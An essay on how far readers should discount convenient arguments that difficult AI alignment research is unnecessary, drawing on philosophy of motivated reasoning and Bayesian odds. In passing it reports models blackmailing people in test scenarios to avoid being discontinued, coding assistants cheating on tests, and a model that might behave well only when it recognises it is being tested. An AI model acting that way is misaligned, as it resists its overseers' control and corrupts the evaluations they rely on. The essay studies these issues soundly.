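# How much to discount arguments that the hard work of AI alignment is unnecessary

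## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers have worked on it as a technical problem since the early 2000s, first at small nonprofits and later also at the companies that build the most capable systems. Some arguments, a few of them from people within the field, conclude that the difficult part of this research is unnecessary. Many people would like this to be true, which should affect how much a reader trusts the arguments.

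Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his job in December 2025. According to *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He had argued this a month earlier in a blog post, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025). This was a large change from an older profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, where he had written that humanity would probably lose control of its future if alignment methods did not improve. In his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he calls alignment solved for models of the current kind but still offers to supervise projects on future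 ones. He also went back to a footnote in *Alignment will happen by default* to call one of his side remarks "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

The question is what a reader should make of an argument like his. Almost anyone would welcome its conclusion, including parents and people who own shares in AI companies. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved in the same direction in January 2026. According to Transformer, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

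A conclusion is convenient for someone when its truth, or merely its acceptance, serves that person's interests or wishes. Everyone alive gains if alignment really is easy, whereas a company raising money this year gains if investors believe it is easy, at least until something goes wrong. Convenience is grounds for suspicion because people often gather and weigh evidence in a way that favours the belief they want, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. But a welcome conclusion can still be true, and Garriga-Alonso may have found his evidence before he felt any relief. The reader therefore needs a discount, meaning an amount by which the argument should move them less because of how someone produced it or who gains from it. The discount should be more than zero, because ignoring convenience would be credulous, but less than total, because a reader who dismissed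 every convenient argument could never learn that a problem had turned out to be easy.

### What counts as hard alignment work

Companies do a good deal of alignment work for commercial reasons. Coding assistants that cheat on their tests and chatbots that lie to customers are worse products. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, describes one repair in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In test scenarios, many models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike's colleagues made some extra training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and its rate fell to essentially zero from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Staff could see the fault, write examples against it and check whether it had gone. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce.

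Hard alignment work is research beyond the training and testing that companies would do anyway to sell a usable product. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, describes two problems that this research has to address. The first is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If a person can tell from a transcript whether a model misbehaved, they can correct it and try again. But a sufficiently capable model may do things too complex for people to follow, with flaws too subtle to catch, and then developers have no reliable judgment of its behavior to train it on. The second is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well in situations nobody can check. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the aim is for developers to be able to conclude that a model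 is in fact aligned when their alignment process appears to succeed.

This research includes developing methods for reading a model's internal computations and ways of using AI to extend human oversight. Researchers also build models with deliberate faults to test whether their methods would find them.

People can disagree about where ordinary product work ends. In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the pseudonymous writer plex strictly separates getting today's systems to do roughly what people ask from understanding how to build minds that would stay safe after becoming far superhuman. plex says the first kind of work attracts more effort partly because it brings immediate rewards, gives quick experimental feedback and is easier for funders to judge. plex guesses that only tens of people worldwide work on what look like the main open questions of the second kind.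 Under a broader definition, hard alignment work is whatever companies would not do anyway. This includes Hubinger's experiments with faulty models, even though they are experiments and a company funds them.

### Five conclusions and the people they suit

At least five different conclusions can lead someone to think the hard work not worth doing.

Garriga-Alonso argues that current methods suffice. People often call this view alignment by default. It holds that ordinary, competent development will produce aligned AI without a special research effort. *Senses of alignment by default*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, describes a version that relies on the market. In this version, companies will not release dangerously misaligned systems because they want to avoid harming their customers and themselves. Light regulation would then be enough, and perhaps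 more than enough. AI companies and their investors gain most if governments believe this. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe systems are possible but that companies will not build them without regulation. According to Transformer, he thinks AI would have to become millions of times safer before it was as unlikely to cause a disaster as people expect a nuclear reactor to be. A company excused from that work saves a great deal of money and time. On a smaller scale, a researcher who is tired of the subject gains a good reason to leave it. Organisations and researchers lose if their grants, jobs and standing depend on the problem remaining open.

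Another conclusion is that AI systems will do the work. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike does not conclude that people can stop working on alignment, and neither does Hubinger, who likes the plan but thinks people must still work on the hard parts. Others could easily draw that conclusion, though. It suits the AI companies particularly well, because it makes building a more capable model part of the safety plan. Human researchers stand to lose, especially those outside the companies, who may not have access to the strongest models. There is already pressure on jobs. Leike mentions an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep their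 AI assistants and coding tools.

Some people expect capable AI to have good values anyway, because they think a mind that surpassed humans at science would surpass them at ethics too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley now known for its pessimism, was founded on this belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, according to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. The belief suits anyone who wants to build AI quickly, since it implies that building faster brings a good outcome sooner. It is less convenient for a company or government that wants obedient machines, because a system with good values of its own might refuse their orders.

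Alignment work may also be too early. If systems much more capable than people are decades away, researchers today may be studying the wrong machines. Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, was asked at a summit in India in 2026 whether superintelligence would come soon. He answered "possibly not in mine", meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Companies that would rather not face new rules gain from this view, as do scientists who prefer to work on something else. The leading developers have mixed incentives, because part of their appeal to investors is the promise that very powerful systems are close. In Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026), an article about forecasts of job losses, LeCun says that chief executives have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. His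 own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, gains if people doubt its rivals' claims.

Last, the work may be hopeless. That differs from being unnecessary, but it has much the same implication for someone deciding whether to fund or join the research. MIRI comes closest to this view. It thinks the field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and in 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, while keeping some research going. Its main policy aim is an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's technical governance team, proposes terms for one. Campaigners for a halt gain if people believe that research cannot succeed in time, since that belief rules out the main alternative to their proposal. AI companies would lose a great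 deal from a halt, and alignment researchers elsewhere would lose a great deal if their funders concluded that the money was wasted.

The conclusion is both convenient and painful for MIRI. It supports the campaign MIRI now runs, but it also obliges MIRI to state on its own website that more than twenty years of its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency. Garriga-Alonso's conclusion was similarly mixed for him. It freed him to recommend other causes, including the end of factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but it lowered the value of the expertise he had spent years acquiring. He also wrote that people who work on a problem have the opposite incentive, to make it seem bigger, for the sake of their jobs and their self-importance.

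It is also hard to tell how much people's employers influence their arguments. Rohin Shah heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he argued that developers can work on the underlying challenges now and will see problems coming. That view suits a company that sells AI, but a strong enough version of it would leave Shah's team with little to do. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in June 2026 that nobody has a strong argument that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence will work. His new alignment nonprofit, Resolution, is hiring and may benefit from alarm about AI, but he may just as well have started it because he was already alarmed.

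A researcher who wants grants does best if alignment is very hard but solvable, and loses out if it is trivial or impossible. Chris Olah of Anthropic once drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. According to *How hard a problem is alignment?*, another LessWrong post, clear evidence for the Apollo level would justify far more research funding; the post puts the cost of Apollo at roughly $200 billion in today's money. Clear evidence that alignment is impossible would instead justify an enforced pause.

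### Odds, priors and likelihood ratios

Putting a size on a discount takes a little arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a probability of 50% is even odds, 1 to 1. The prior is the probability that a reader gives a claim before considering a particular argument or piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio expresses how strong the evidence is: how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds the reader should hold afterwards:

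posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor thinks a new model has a one in five chance of being aligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes a test that 80% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/4 by 4 gives 1, so the auditor should now hold even odds.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such models, 20 are aligned and 16 of those pass. The other 80 are misaligned, and 16 of those also pass. The auditor therefore ends up with a 50% probability that a model that passed is aligned, even though the test is right 80% of the time, because misaligned models were four times as common to begin with.

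An argument can be treated as evidence in the same way as the test. The ratio is then how much more likely the reader would be to meet an argument this persuasive if its conclusion were true than if it were false. If people who wanted the conclusion would have produced and spread a persuasive case for it either way, the ratio falls towards 1. The discount is the size of that fall. For example, a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) and uses a ratio of 4 ends at even odds. If they cut the ratio to 2, they end at 1 to 2 (about 33%), and if they cut it to 1, they stay at 20%.

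## Why a convenient belief is suspect

Cutting a likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 because a conclusion is welcome makes sense only if welcome conclusions tend to rest on weaker reasoning. The philosopher Alex Worsnip argues that they do in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* (2023). In one of Worsnip's examples, Connor, a billionaire who would gain a great deal if the government abolished income tax, has become convinced that taxing income is theft. In another, Amy, a conservative Supreme Court judge, believes that judges should set their politics aside and apply the plain original meaning of a statute. But whenever she works out that meaning, it supports the ruling her politics would favour.

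Worsnip stipulates that both of them are sincere, so Connor is not lying to get a lower tax bill. He has a fairly sophisticated case, and he thinks it should persuade people who are not billionaires. His belief looks odd because it fits his interests so neatly. We can be suspicious of it without thinking it wrong, since serious people with nothing to gain hold the same view.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

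1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient for you, that is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is at least some evidence that the belief is irrational, usually because your evidence supports it less well than you think.
3. When you get evidence that one of your beliefs is irrational, you should become less confident in it.
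4. So the convenience of a belief should make you less confident in it.

Worsnip addresses this argument to the person who holds the belief, but readers of Garriga-Alonso's post are judging someone else's. The argument still applies, because a reason for Connor to trust his case less is also a reason for his audience to trust it less. Most readers of the post would also like alignment to be easy, so they have to allow for their own wishes as well as Garriga-Alonso's.

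### How a wish becomes a belief

Sometimes it suits a person for a belief to be true. If taxing income really is unjust, Connor never has to choose between justice and his money. At other times it suits them to hold the belief, whether or not it is true. Amy could privately admit that she bends the law to her politics, but judges do not like to think of themselves that way, so she is more comfortable believing that the law supports her views.

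Wishful thinking involves a convenient truth. A person wants something to be true, and this helps make them believe it, as when parents conclude that alignment is easy because they want their children to be safe. Motivated reasoning, in Worsnip's strict sense, involves a comfortable belief, one that the person wants to hold. For example, a researcher might want to believe something that would let them leave the field without feeling guilty. Worsnip thinks motivated reasoning is usually the more likely explanation of a convenient belief, but the argument applies to both.

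A belief can also be comfortable because it removes a hard choice. Worsnip's example is Bernie, a socialist politician with deep ties to the unions, who supports protectionist trade policies. Many economists argue that these policies keep people in developing countries poor. But Bernie thinks free trade would hurt poor people abroad too, so he never has to weigh American workers' interests against those of much poorer people. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this habit of believing that every consideration favors the same side "belief overkill". People who hope that AI will soon cure diseases have a similar motive to think it will be safe, because otherwise they would have to weigh earlier cures against a risk of catastrophe.

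Levy (2020), in *Suspiciously convenient belief*, uses the phrase more narrowly, for beliefs about what will happen if people follow one's moral recommendations. On controversial issues, each side expects its own recommendations to have much better consequences than its opponents', even when judged by goods that both sides value. This happens even when people did not reach their moral view by considering consequences. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty on principle may also be confident that it does not deter murder. Levy concludes that people should be less confident in these factual assessments. Bernie's belief arguably fits this definition, but Connor's and Amy's do not.

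People cannot usually believe something just because they want to. According to Worsnip, drawing on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, the wish affects their beliefs indirectly, by changing how they handle evidence. Suppose a researcher hopes that current alignment methods will be enough. Her hope can affect what she looks for, so that she reads about the repairs that worked and keeps putting off the reports of failures. It can also affect how much weight she gives to what she finds. When an experiment shows a model deceiving its developers, she searches for flaws in the set-up and finds some, because most experiments have flaws, but she searches less hard when the result is reassuring. Finally, her hope can affect what she takes a result to show. If a model passes every honesty test, she concludes that it is honest, although a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would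 also pass.

By the end she has a good deal of real evidence and a belief that seems to follow from it. If she asks herself why she holds the belief, she will remember reading papers and judging experiments but not the hope, because it usually influences her without her noticing. Each step felt like ordinary research, and she can sincerely expect her case to persuade a neutral colleague. So a reader learns very little when an author reports searching their conscience and finding no bias, since biased and unbiased authors would both report this.

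### Why a pattern is more telling than a single belief

Worsnip gives two grounds for the first premise. One is that motivated reasoning is common. Psychologists have found it in beliefs about the death penalty, climate change, the health effects of caffeine and people's own abilities, and among people of different politics and levels of education. Measurements are needed to tell how far it shifts their judgment. The other ground is that a convenient belief is exactly what motivated reasoning would produce, while unbiased reasoning could reach one only by coincidence.

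Coincidence becomes a less plausible explanation as convenient beliefs accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a fair reading of a statute would agree with Amy's politics 50% of the time and a biased reading would agree 90% of the time. One convenient ruling is then 1.8 times as likely if Amy is biased. Someone who began with a 20% probability that she is biased (odds of 1 to 4) should move only to about 31%. Ten convenient rulings in a row are 1.8^10, or about 357, times as likely if she is biased, which raises the odds to about 89 to 1, or nearly 99%.

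The multiplication assumes that the ten rulings are separate pieces of evidence. If they all follow from one principle that Amy settled on years ago, they are closer to a single convenient belief. Optimistic views about alignment often come as a set in the same way. A person who thinks that current methods work will naturally also think that light regulation is enough and that a halt would be a mistake. Those further views add little to the suspicion because they follow from the first. It would be more suspicious if someone reached only convenient answers to several unrelated questions, such as how well tests detect deception, how soon powerful systems will arrive and how responsibly their own employer behaves.

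Patterns across people can also be evidence of bias. Worsnip says that if many judges with different politics all find that the law supports their own views, bias is probably affecting every side, and no judge should assume that they are the exception. Employers and their staff can show a similar pattern, but another possible explanation is that people choose where to work partly because of what they already believe, as Irving may have done. If someone held a belief before they had anything to gain from it, the gain cannot have caused the belief, although it may make the belief harder to give up. So it is useful to know what people believed before they had that incentive.

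### From biased reasoning to lower confidence

Worsnip admits that the second premise has exceptions. A person who gathered only favourable evidence may believe exactly what that evidence supports. Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational. Thomas Kelly thinks it is not, because he regards the choice of what evidence to gather as a practical matter. Bernhard Salow argues that evidence loses its force once you know that you selected it to favour one side. Someone's wishes may also, by luck, draw them to the arguments that really are better.

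Worsnip replies that nobody can tell by introspection which of these cases they are in. Evidence of motivated reasoning is therefore still some evidence of irrationality, even if a few motivated reasoners have done nothing wrong. The dispute between Kelly and Salow makes little difference to a reader, because an argument built from selected evidence is weaker than it looks, whether or not its author was irrational to believe it.

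A more serious difficulty is that whatever makes a belief convenient for someone can also make that person better informed. Employees of an AI company have an interest in thinking that its models are safe, but they also have access to those models and see test results that outsiders do not. Learning that someone works there should make a reader suspect bias more and ignorance less, so it could either raise or lower the reader's trust in them. Worsnip's premises still hold when everything else is equal, but a company's staff and its outside critics seldom differ only in their interests.

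The third premise concerns what philosophers call higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines it as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. A standard example is a pilot, Aisha, who is flying an unpressurised plane and works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then learns that at her altitude a lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning without her noticing. This has no bearing on how much fuel she has, but most people would say that she should now be less sure of reaching the airport. Worsnip thinks the same of Connor once he notices how well his view of taxation suits him. The premise requires each of them only to be less confident in the belief, not to give it up altogether.

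### Does the cause of a belief matter at all?

Some philosophers would reject Worsnip's conclusion. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White first gives an example of a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child is named Owen. In "you only believe that because you are rich," by contrast, the cause is not a reason for the belief, and White doubts that hearing such a remark should change a person's confidence much.

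Worsnip discusses an example in which White imagines two ways people might disagree about a question. Their opinions might be scattered at random, or they might line up closely with people's backgrounds or interests. White thinks a person has equal reason for doubt in both cases, because the reason is the disagreement itself, whatever caused it.

Worsnip answers that the cause of a disagreement gives further evidence about how people reasoned. When opinions are scattered at random, the disagreement shows at most that one side is irrational, perhaps only through an ordinary mistake. When opinions follow interests, both sides have probably been reasoning towards what suits them. This reply seems right, and there is a further reason to accept it. Suppose that 100 researchers are evenly split on whether current alignment methods are enough. If the split has nothing to do with money, the agreement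 of 50 people is some evidence for their view, because they may have reached it independently. If all the optimists own shares in AI companies and all the pessimists live on alignment grants, a shared motive could explain each group's agreement, so that agreement is much weaker evidence.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, adds that the cause of a belief can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, that opinion would still be unreliable. Nearly everyone would welcome the conclusion that alignment is easy, so if people came to agree on it, a reader would still have to ask how much of the agreement came from wanting it to be true.

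White also points out that harmless causes of belief are very common. He would not believe that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but his studies have no bearing on when Hume was born. If every such cause counted against a belief, people would have to give up most of what they know. Worsnip replies that convenience suggests bad reasoning, whereas having studied philosophy does not suggest that anyone reasoned badly about Hume's date of birth. I think this reply is decisive.

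White suggests, more practically, that a person who finds an irrelevant cause for their belief should re-examine their arguments, and lower their confidence only if the arguments turn out to be weak. Worsnip objects that the wish that distorted the first assessment will also distort the second. If Connor rereads his case against taxation, he will probably find it as convincing as before.

This is a good objection to rereading, but not to every kind of second look. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) defends a version of White's suggestion for "gray cases", in which a person has reason to worry but not enough to change their mind. In one example, Jane has spent two months researching Catherine the Great in a library. A friend tells her that forgeries have replaced some historical documents in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. The chance that it was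 hers is too small to make her abandon her findings, but large enough to justify calling the librarian. The call is useful because the librarian knows things that Jane does not. Someone who hopes that alignment is easy can do something similar by asking a critic who hopes for the opposite to check the argument, or by writing down before an experiment what result would count against their view. Until they do, following Worsnip's advice to lower their confidence seems safer.

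### Tal's dilemma

Eyal Tal, in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* (2020), argues that people should ignore evidence about their own irrationality when deciding what to believe about the world. Suppose Connor assesses some arguments about taxation and then learns he is probably biased. If he assessed them correctly, the warning is misleading. If he assessed them incorrectly, the arguments already required him to change his mind, so the warning is superfluous. Connor does not know which of these is true, but he knows that one of them must be. Tal concludes that the warning should not affect what Connor believes about taxation.

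Tal compares this to a traveller who has a duty to reach Rome. She has directions that she knows are accurate and can easily follow. Someone offers her another set, which may be quicker or may lead somewhere else, and she can use only one. She should keep the directions she has. Tal likens a person's original evidence to the accurate directions, because it always supports whatever it is rational for them to believe.

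Unlike the traveller, who can read her directions, people often misjudge what their evidence supports. Tal accepts this, and agrees that someone who wants their beliefs to fit the evidence would do well to heed the warning. But Tal regards heeding it as prudence, like sleeping well before thinking about a hard problem. Sleep helps people reason well, yet a belief is not irrational just because the person who holds it was tired.

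Tal supports the distinction with the case of Watson, who is terrible at assessing evidence but has decent instincts. Experts tell Watson that on a certain question he is slightly more likely to reach the belief his evidence supports by following his hunch than by thinking carefully. Tal says following the hunch would still be irrational. Likewise, warnings about bias may help people reach the rational belief without being part of what makes it rational.

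Worsnip replies that "superfluous" can mean two things. If it means useless, then it makes sense to ignore superfluous information, but a warning is not superfluous to someone who has made a mistake, since it may be the only thing that alerts them to it. If it means that the warning supports the same conclusion as the original evidence, then a correct warning is superfluous, but this is no reason to ignore it unless the person already knows that they have reached that conclusion. On either meaning, the argument works only for a perfect reasoner, who would never need the warning.

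Worsnip also doubts that the two halves of the dilemma are equally common. When there is good evidence that someone has reasoned badly, they usually have. Philosophers can lose sight of this when they discuss examples in which they stipulate that the person's original reasoning was sound, because the evidence against it is then misleading. In real life, Connor would have no such guarantee about his reasoning.

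The reply succeeds for anyone who wants accurate beliefs. Tal may be right that rationality, in a strict sense, depends only on the original evidence, but concedes that people who want to follow that evidence should often take the warning seriously. A funder deciding whether to support alignment research needs to know how much to rely on an argument. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether adjusting for bias is rational or merely prudent. Similarly, Aisha should not fly on to the distant airport just because her fuel gauge already supported the right answer.

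It may also be hard to set higher-order evidence aside in the way Tal proposes. Hedden and Dorst (2022), in *(Almost) all evidence is higher-order evidence*, argue that, on standard assumptions, nearly every piece of evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think. If so, people who wanted to ignore higher-order evidence would first have to separate it from almost everything else they learn.

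### The genetic fallacy

A more familiar objection is that a belief's origin has no bearing on its truth, and that arguing from one to the other is the genetic fallacy. Connor's wealth does not make taxation just or unjust, so on this view his critics should answer his arguments and ignore his wealth.

Worsnip agrees that Connor's wealth is not evidence about taxation itself, but says it is evidence about how well Connor has reasoned, and that using it this way is not a fallacy. Often a bad argument can't simply be refuted. Someone who has reasoned towards a welcome conclusion may have made no obvious error, but given one consideration slightly too much weight and another slightly too little, and it is very hard to prove what the right weights were. Or the whole case may rest on a premise about values that nobody can conclusively show to be false. Such arguments are especially hard to challenge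 under a rule against discussing motives.

The objection has force when readers can check an argument completely. Once someone has verified each step of a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter whether its author wanted the result to be true. Few arguments about the difficulty of alignment can be checked this way. Most depend on how far results from present models will carry over to more capable ones, and on how much a good test result should reassure anyone. These are questions about how to weigh evidence, of the kind Worsnip describes. Readers should still examine the arguments first, then consider the author's motives for the parts they cannot check.

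### When an influence should count

Worsnip's argument could lead to too much doubt if readers applied it to every belief that pleases someone. Vavova offers a way to limit it. In one of Vavova's examples, you take part in an experiment and read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that they do. The experimenters later tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, and that they cannot tell you which half you were in. There is now a 50% chance that you were misled. You couldn't dismiss this by replying that pets obviously help, so you must have been in the other half, because that reply relies on the judgment that the experimenters have called into question.

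Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. How far they should revise, and even in which direction, depends on what they know about what influenced the belief. The rule applies only when there is evidence that makes an error probable, not merely possible. It therefore doesn't require people to prove their own reliability before believing anything, which would lead to general scepticism.

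The philosopher G. A. Cohen faced a harder case. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had thought the two universities equally good, so he had no independent reason to think that Harvard's philosophers were the ones who were wrong, and Vavova says that he should have become less confident. He could have kept his view if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and their students more likely to copy them.

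By this standard, some welcome conclusions about alignment deserve more suspicion than others. An executive raising money on the promise of safe AI has a strong, continuing interest in one answer, and a reader can see this without taking any view on alignment. The case for suspecting Garriga-Alonso of bias is weaker because his interests were mixed. He may still have been tired of the subject or eager for good news, but a reader has less independent reason to think so.

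Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures examine desires, a special case among irrelevant influences, in *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015). A desire to believe something favours one conclusion whatever the evidence turns out to be, whereas a university or a home town might happen to push people towards the truth. According to Worsnip, Avnur and Scott-Kakures think that learning of such a desire undercuts a person's justification for holding the belief as they do, but does not affect whether their evidence supports it. Worsnip thinks they concede too much, because the discovery can also change what the person's total evidence supports.

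On either view, the discovery is about how well someone reasoned. Vavova notes that a person can be perfectly rational and completely wrong. Connor, likewise, may have reasoned badly about taxation and still be right. His bias is a reason for his audience to rely less on his argument, but not to believe the opposite. Similarly, a reader who decides that an author's wishes fully explain an argument for alignment by default should return to the probability they gave alignment by default before reading it, and should not go lower on that ground alone.

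## Convenience, surprise and high stakes are three different reasons for doubt

People who distrust an easy answer may think that the person arguing for it is probably biased, that the answer was improbable before anyone argued for it, or that a mistake would do great harm. Bias weakens the argument, so it lowers the likelihood ratio. An answer that was already improbable has a low prior, for reasons that may have nothing to do with anyone's wishes. The harm from a mistake changes neither the likelihood ratio nor the prior, but it raises the confidence a person needs before acting.

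Suppose someone argues that hard alignment work is unnecessary. Ann starts at even odds, gives the argument a likelihood ratio of 19, and ends up 95% confident. Ben also starts at even odds but cuts the ratio to 6 because he thinks the author is biased, so he ends up at about 86%. Carla accepts the ratio of 19 but starts at 25% (odds of 1 to 3), so she also ends up at about 86%. Dev agrees with Ann's 95% but wants 99% before he cancels a research programme. If an author with nothing to gain made the same argument, Ben would move up to 95%, but Carla and Dev would not move because they already give the argument its full weight.

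### Opera and human welfare

In 2016, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about how to do the most good, described a common kind of surprise that he called "suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare. Oliver then says that giving to the opera is best for that too.

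Oliver loves opera, so he may have looked for reasons to support it. Lewis offers some tests for distinguishing this bias from an insider's knowledge. Oliver's claim would be improbable even from someone who had never heard an opera, because the best option for one aim is rarely the best for another.

The best option for one aim is often not the best for another, partly because aims can compete. In the general population, people who run well also tend to throw well, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance also matters, even when the aims don't compete. The blog post *Why the tails come apart* explains this with a simplified model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above, the most conscientious of the 10 will probably be about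 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 above. Their combined scores are 5.5 and 6, so the richest person is probably not one of the 10 most intelligent. Similarly, opera might do the most for the arts, but many other causes would come close, and one of them would probably do much more for welfare.

How surprised Eleanor should be depends on the number of options and on the correlation between the two aims, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online collection of statistical calculations, estimates how often the same option is best for both aims when scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.25, this happens 58% of the time with two options, 18% with 10 and 11% with 20. For it to happen half the time, the correlation would have to be about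 0.78 with 10 options, 0.85 with 20 and 0.91 with 100.

The tails of the distribution, meaning how often extreme scores occur, also matter. Lewis notes that heavy tails make convergence more likely, because a few options can score far above all the others. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), that depends on which scores are extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* treats the measure being maximised as the sum of the real goal and a discrepancy. If the goal has heavy tails and the discrepancy does not, a very high score on the measure usually reflects a very high score on the goal. If only the discrepancy has heavy tails, a very high score on the measure mostly reflects the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to go with low values of the goal, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

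It would therefore be surprising if one option were the best for both aims, but not if it were good for both. If the aims are correlated, the best option for one will usually do fairly well on the other. If Eleanor knew nothing else about charities, opera would be her best single guess, though probably a wrong one. She would do better to look directly for whatever improves welfare.

### The fastest path and the safest path

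The corresponding claim about AI is that the fastest commercial path is also the safest. OpenAI came close to saying this in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which divided possible futures into four according to whether very capable AI arrives soon or late and whether it then improves slowly or quickly. It said that many at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was an early arrival followed by slow improvement, because an early start seemed to make coordination easier and to leave less spare computing power that could cause a sudden jump once developers learned how to use it. OpenAI earns money by releasing systems, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* also described releasing successive systems and learning from their use as the best way to manage the transition.

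With only four options and a correlation of 0.25, the best option for business would also be the safest about 35% of the time, so a match would be little cause for suspicion. But each quadrant contains many actual plans, which differ in how long to test a model, what to publish and when to pause. It would be far more surprising if the most profitable of these plans were also the safest. Lewis also suggests watching for decisions that stay the same after the aim changes. If a company chose its schedule for commercial reasons, later came to care about safety, and found that the schedule needed no changes, outsiders should want unusually good reasons for keeping it.

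Safety and capability overlap. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that training models on human feedback improved both, and that progress on reasoning models made it possible to monitor their written reasoning. But the essay does not conclude that the fastest path is the safest. It calls racing forward at all costs "absurd" and says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

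Tests of existing models suggest that the correlation is fairly weak. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on tests of knowledge with their behaviour on other tests. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones did better at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 across 40 models. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, had a correlation of 0.34 with knowledge across 41 models. These tests are a crude stand-in for the speed and safety of a company's whole plan, but none of the safety correlations is close to the 0.85 needed for even odds among 20 options.

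"Safest" may not refer to a single aim. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that different tests of the same capability rank models consistently, but different tests of the same kind of safety do not. A plan that was safest in every sense would have to rank first on several separate measures. Aiming for safety directly also seems to work better than hoping for it as a by-product. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, training aimed at safe behaviour reduced the agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict.

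Surprise is a weaker reason to doubt Garriga-Alonso, who claims only that current methods will be good enough. Methods that companies chose in order to sell products could be good enough for safety without being the best possible. We can't work out how likely that is from general facts about correlations, because it depends on how hard alignment is.

### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That amount should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not set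 off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves that question.

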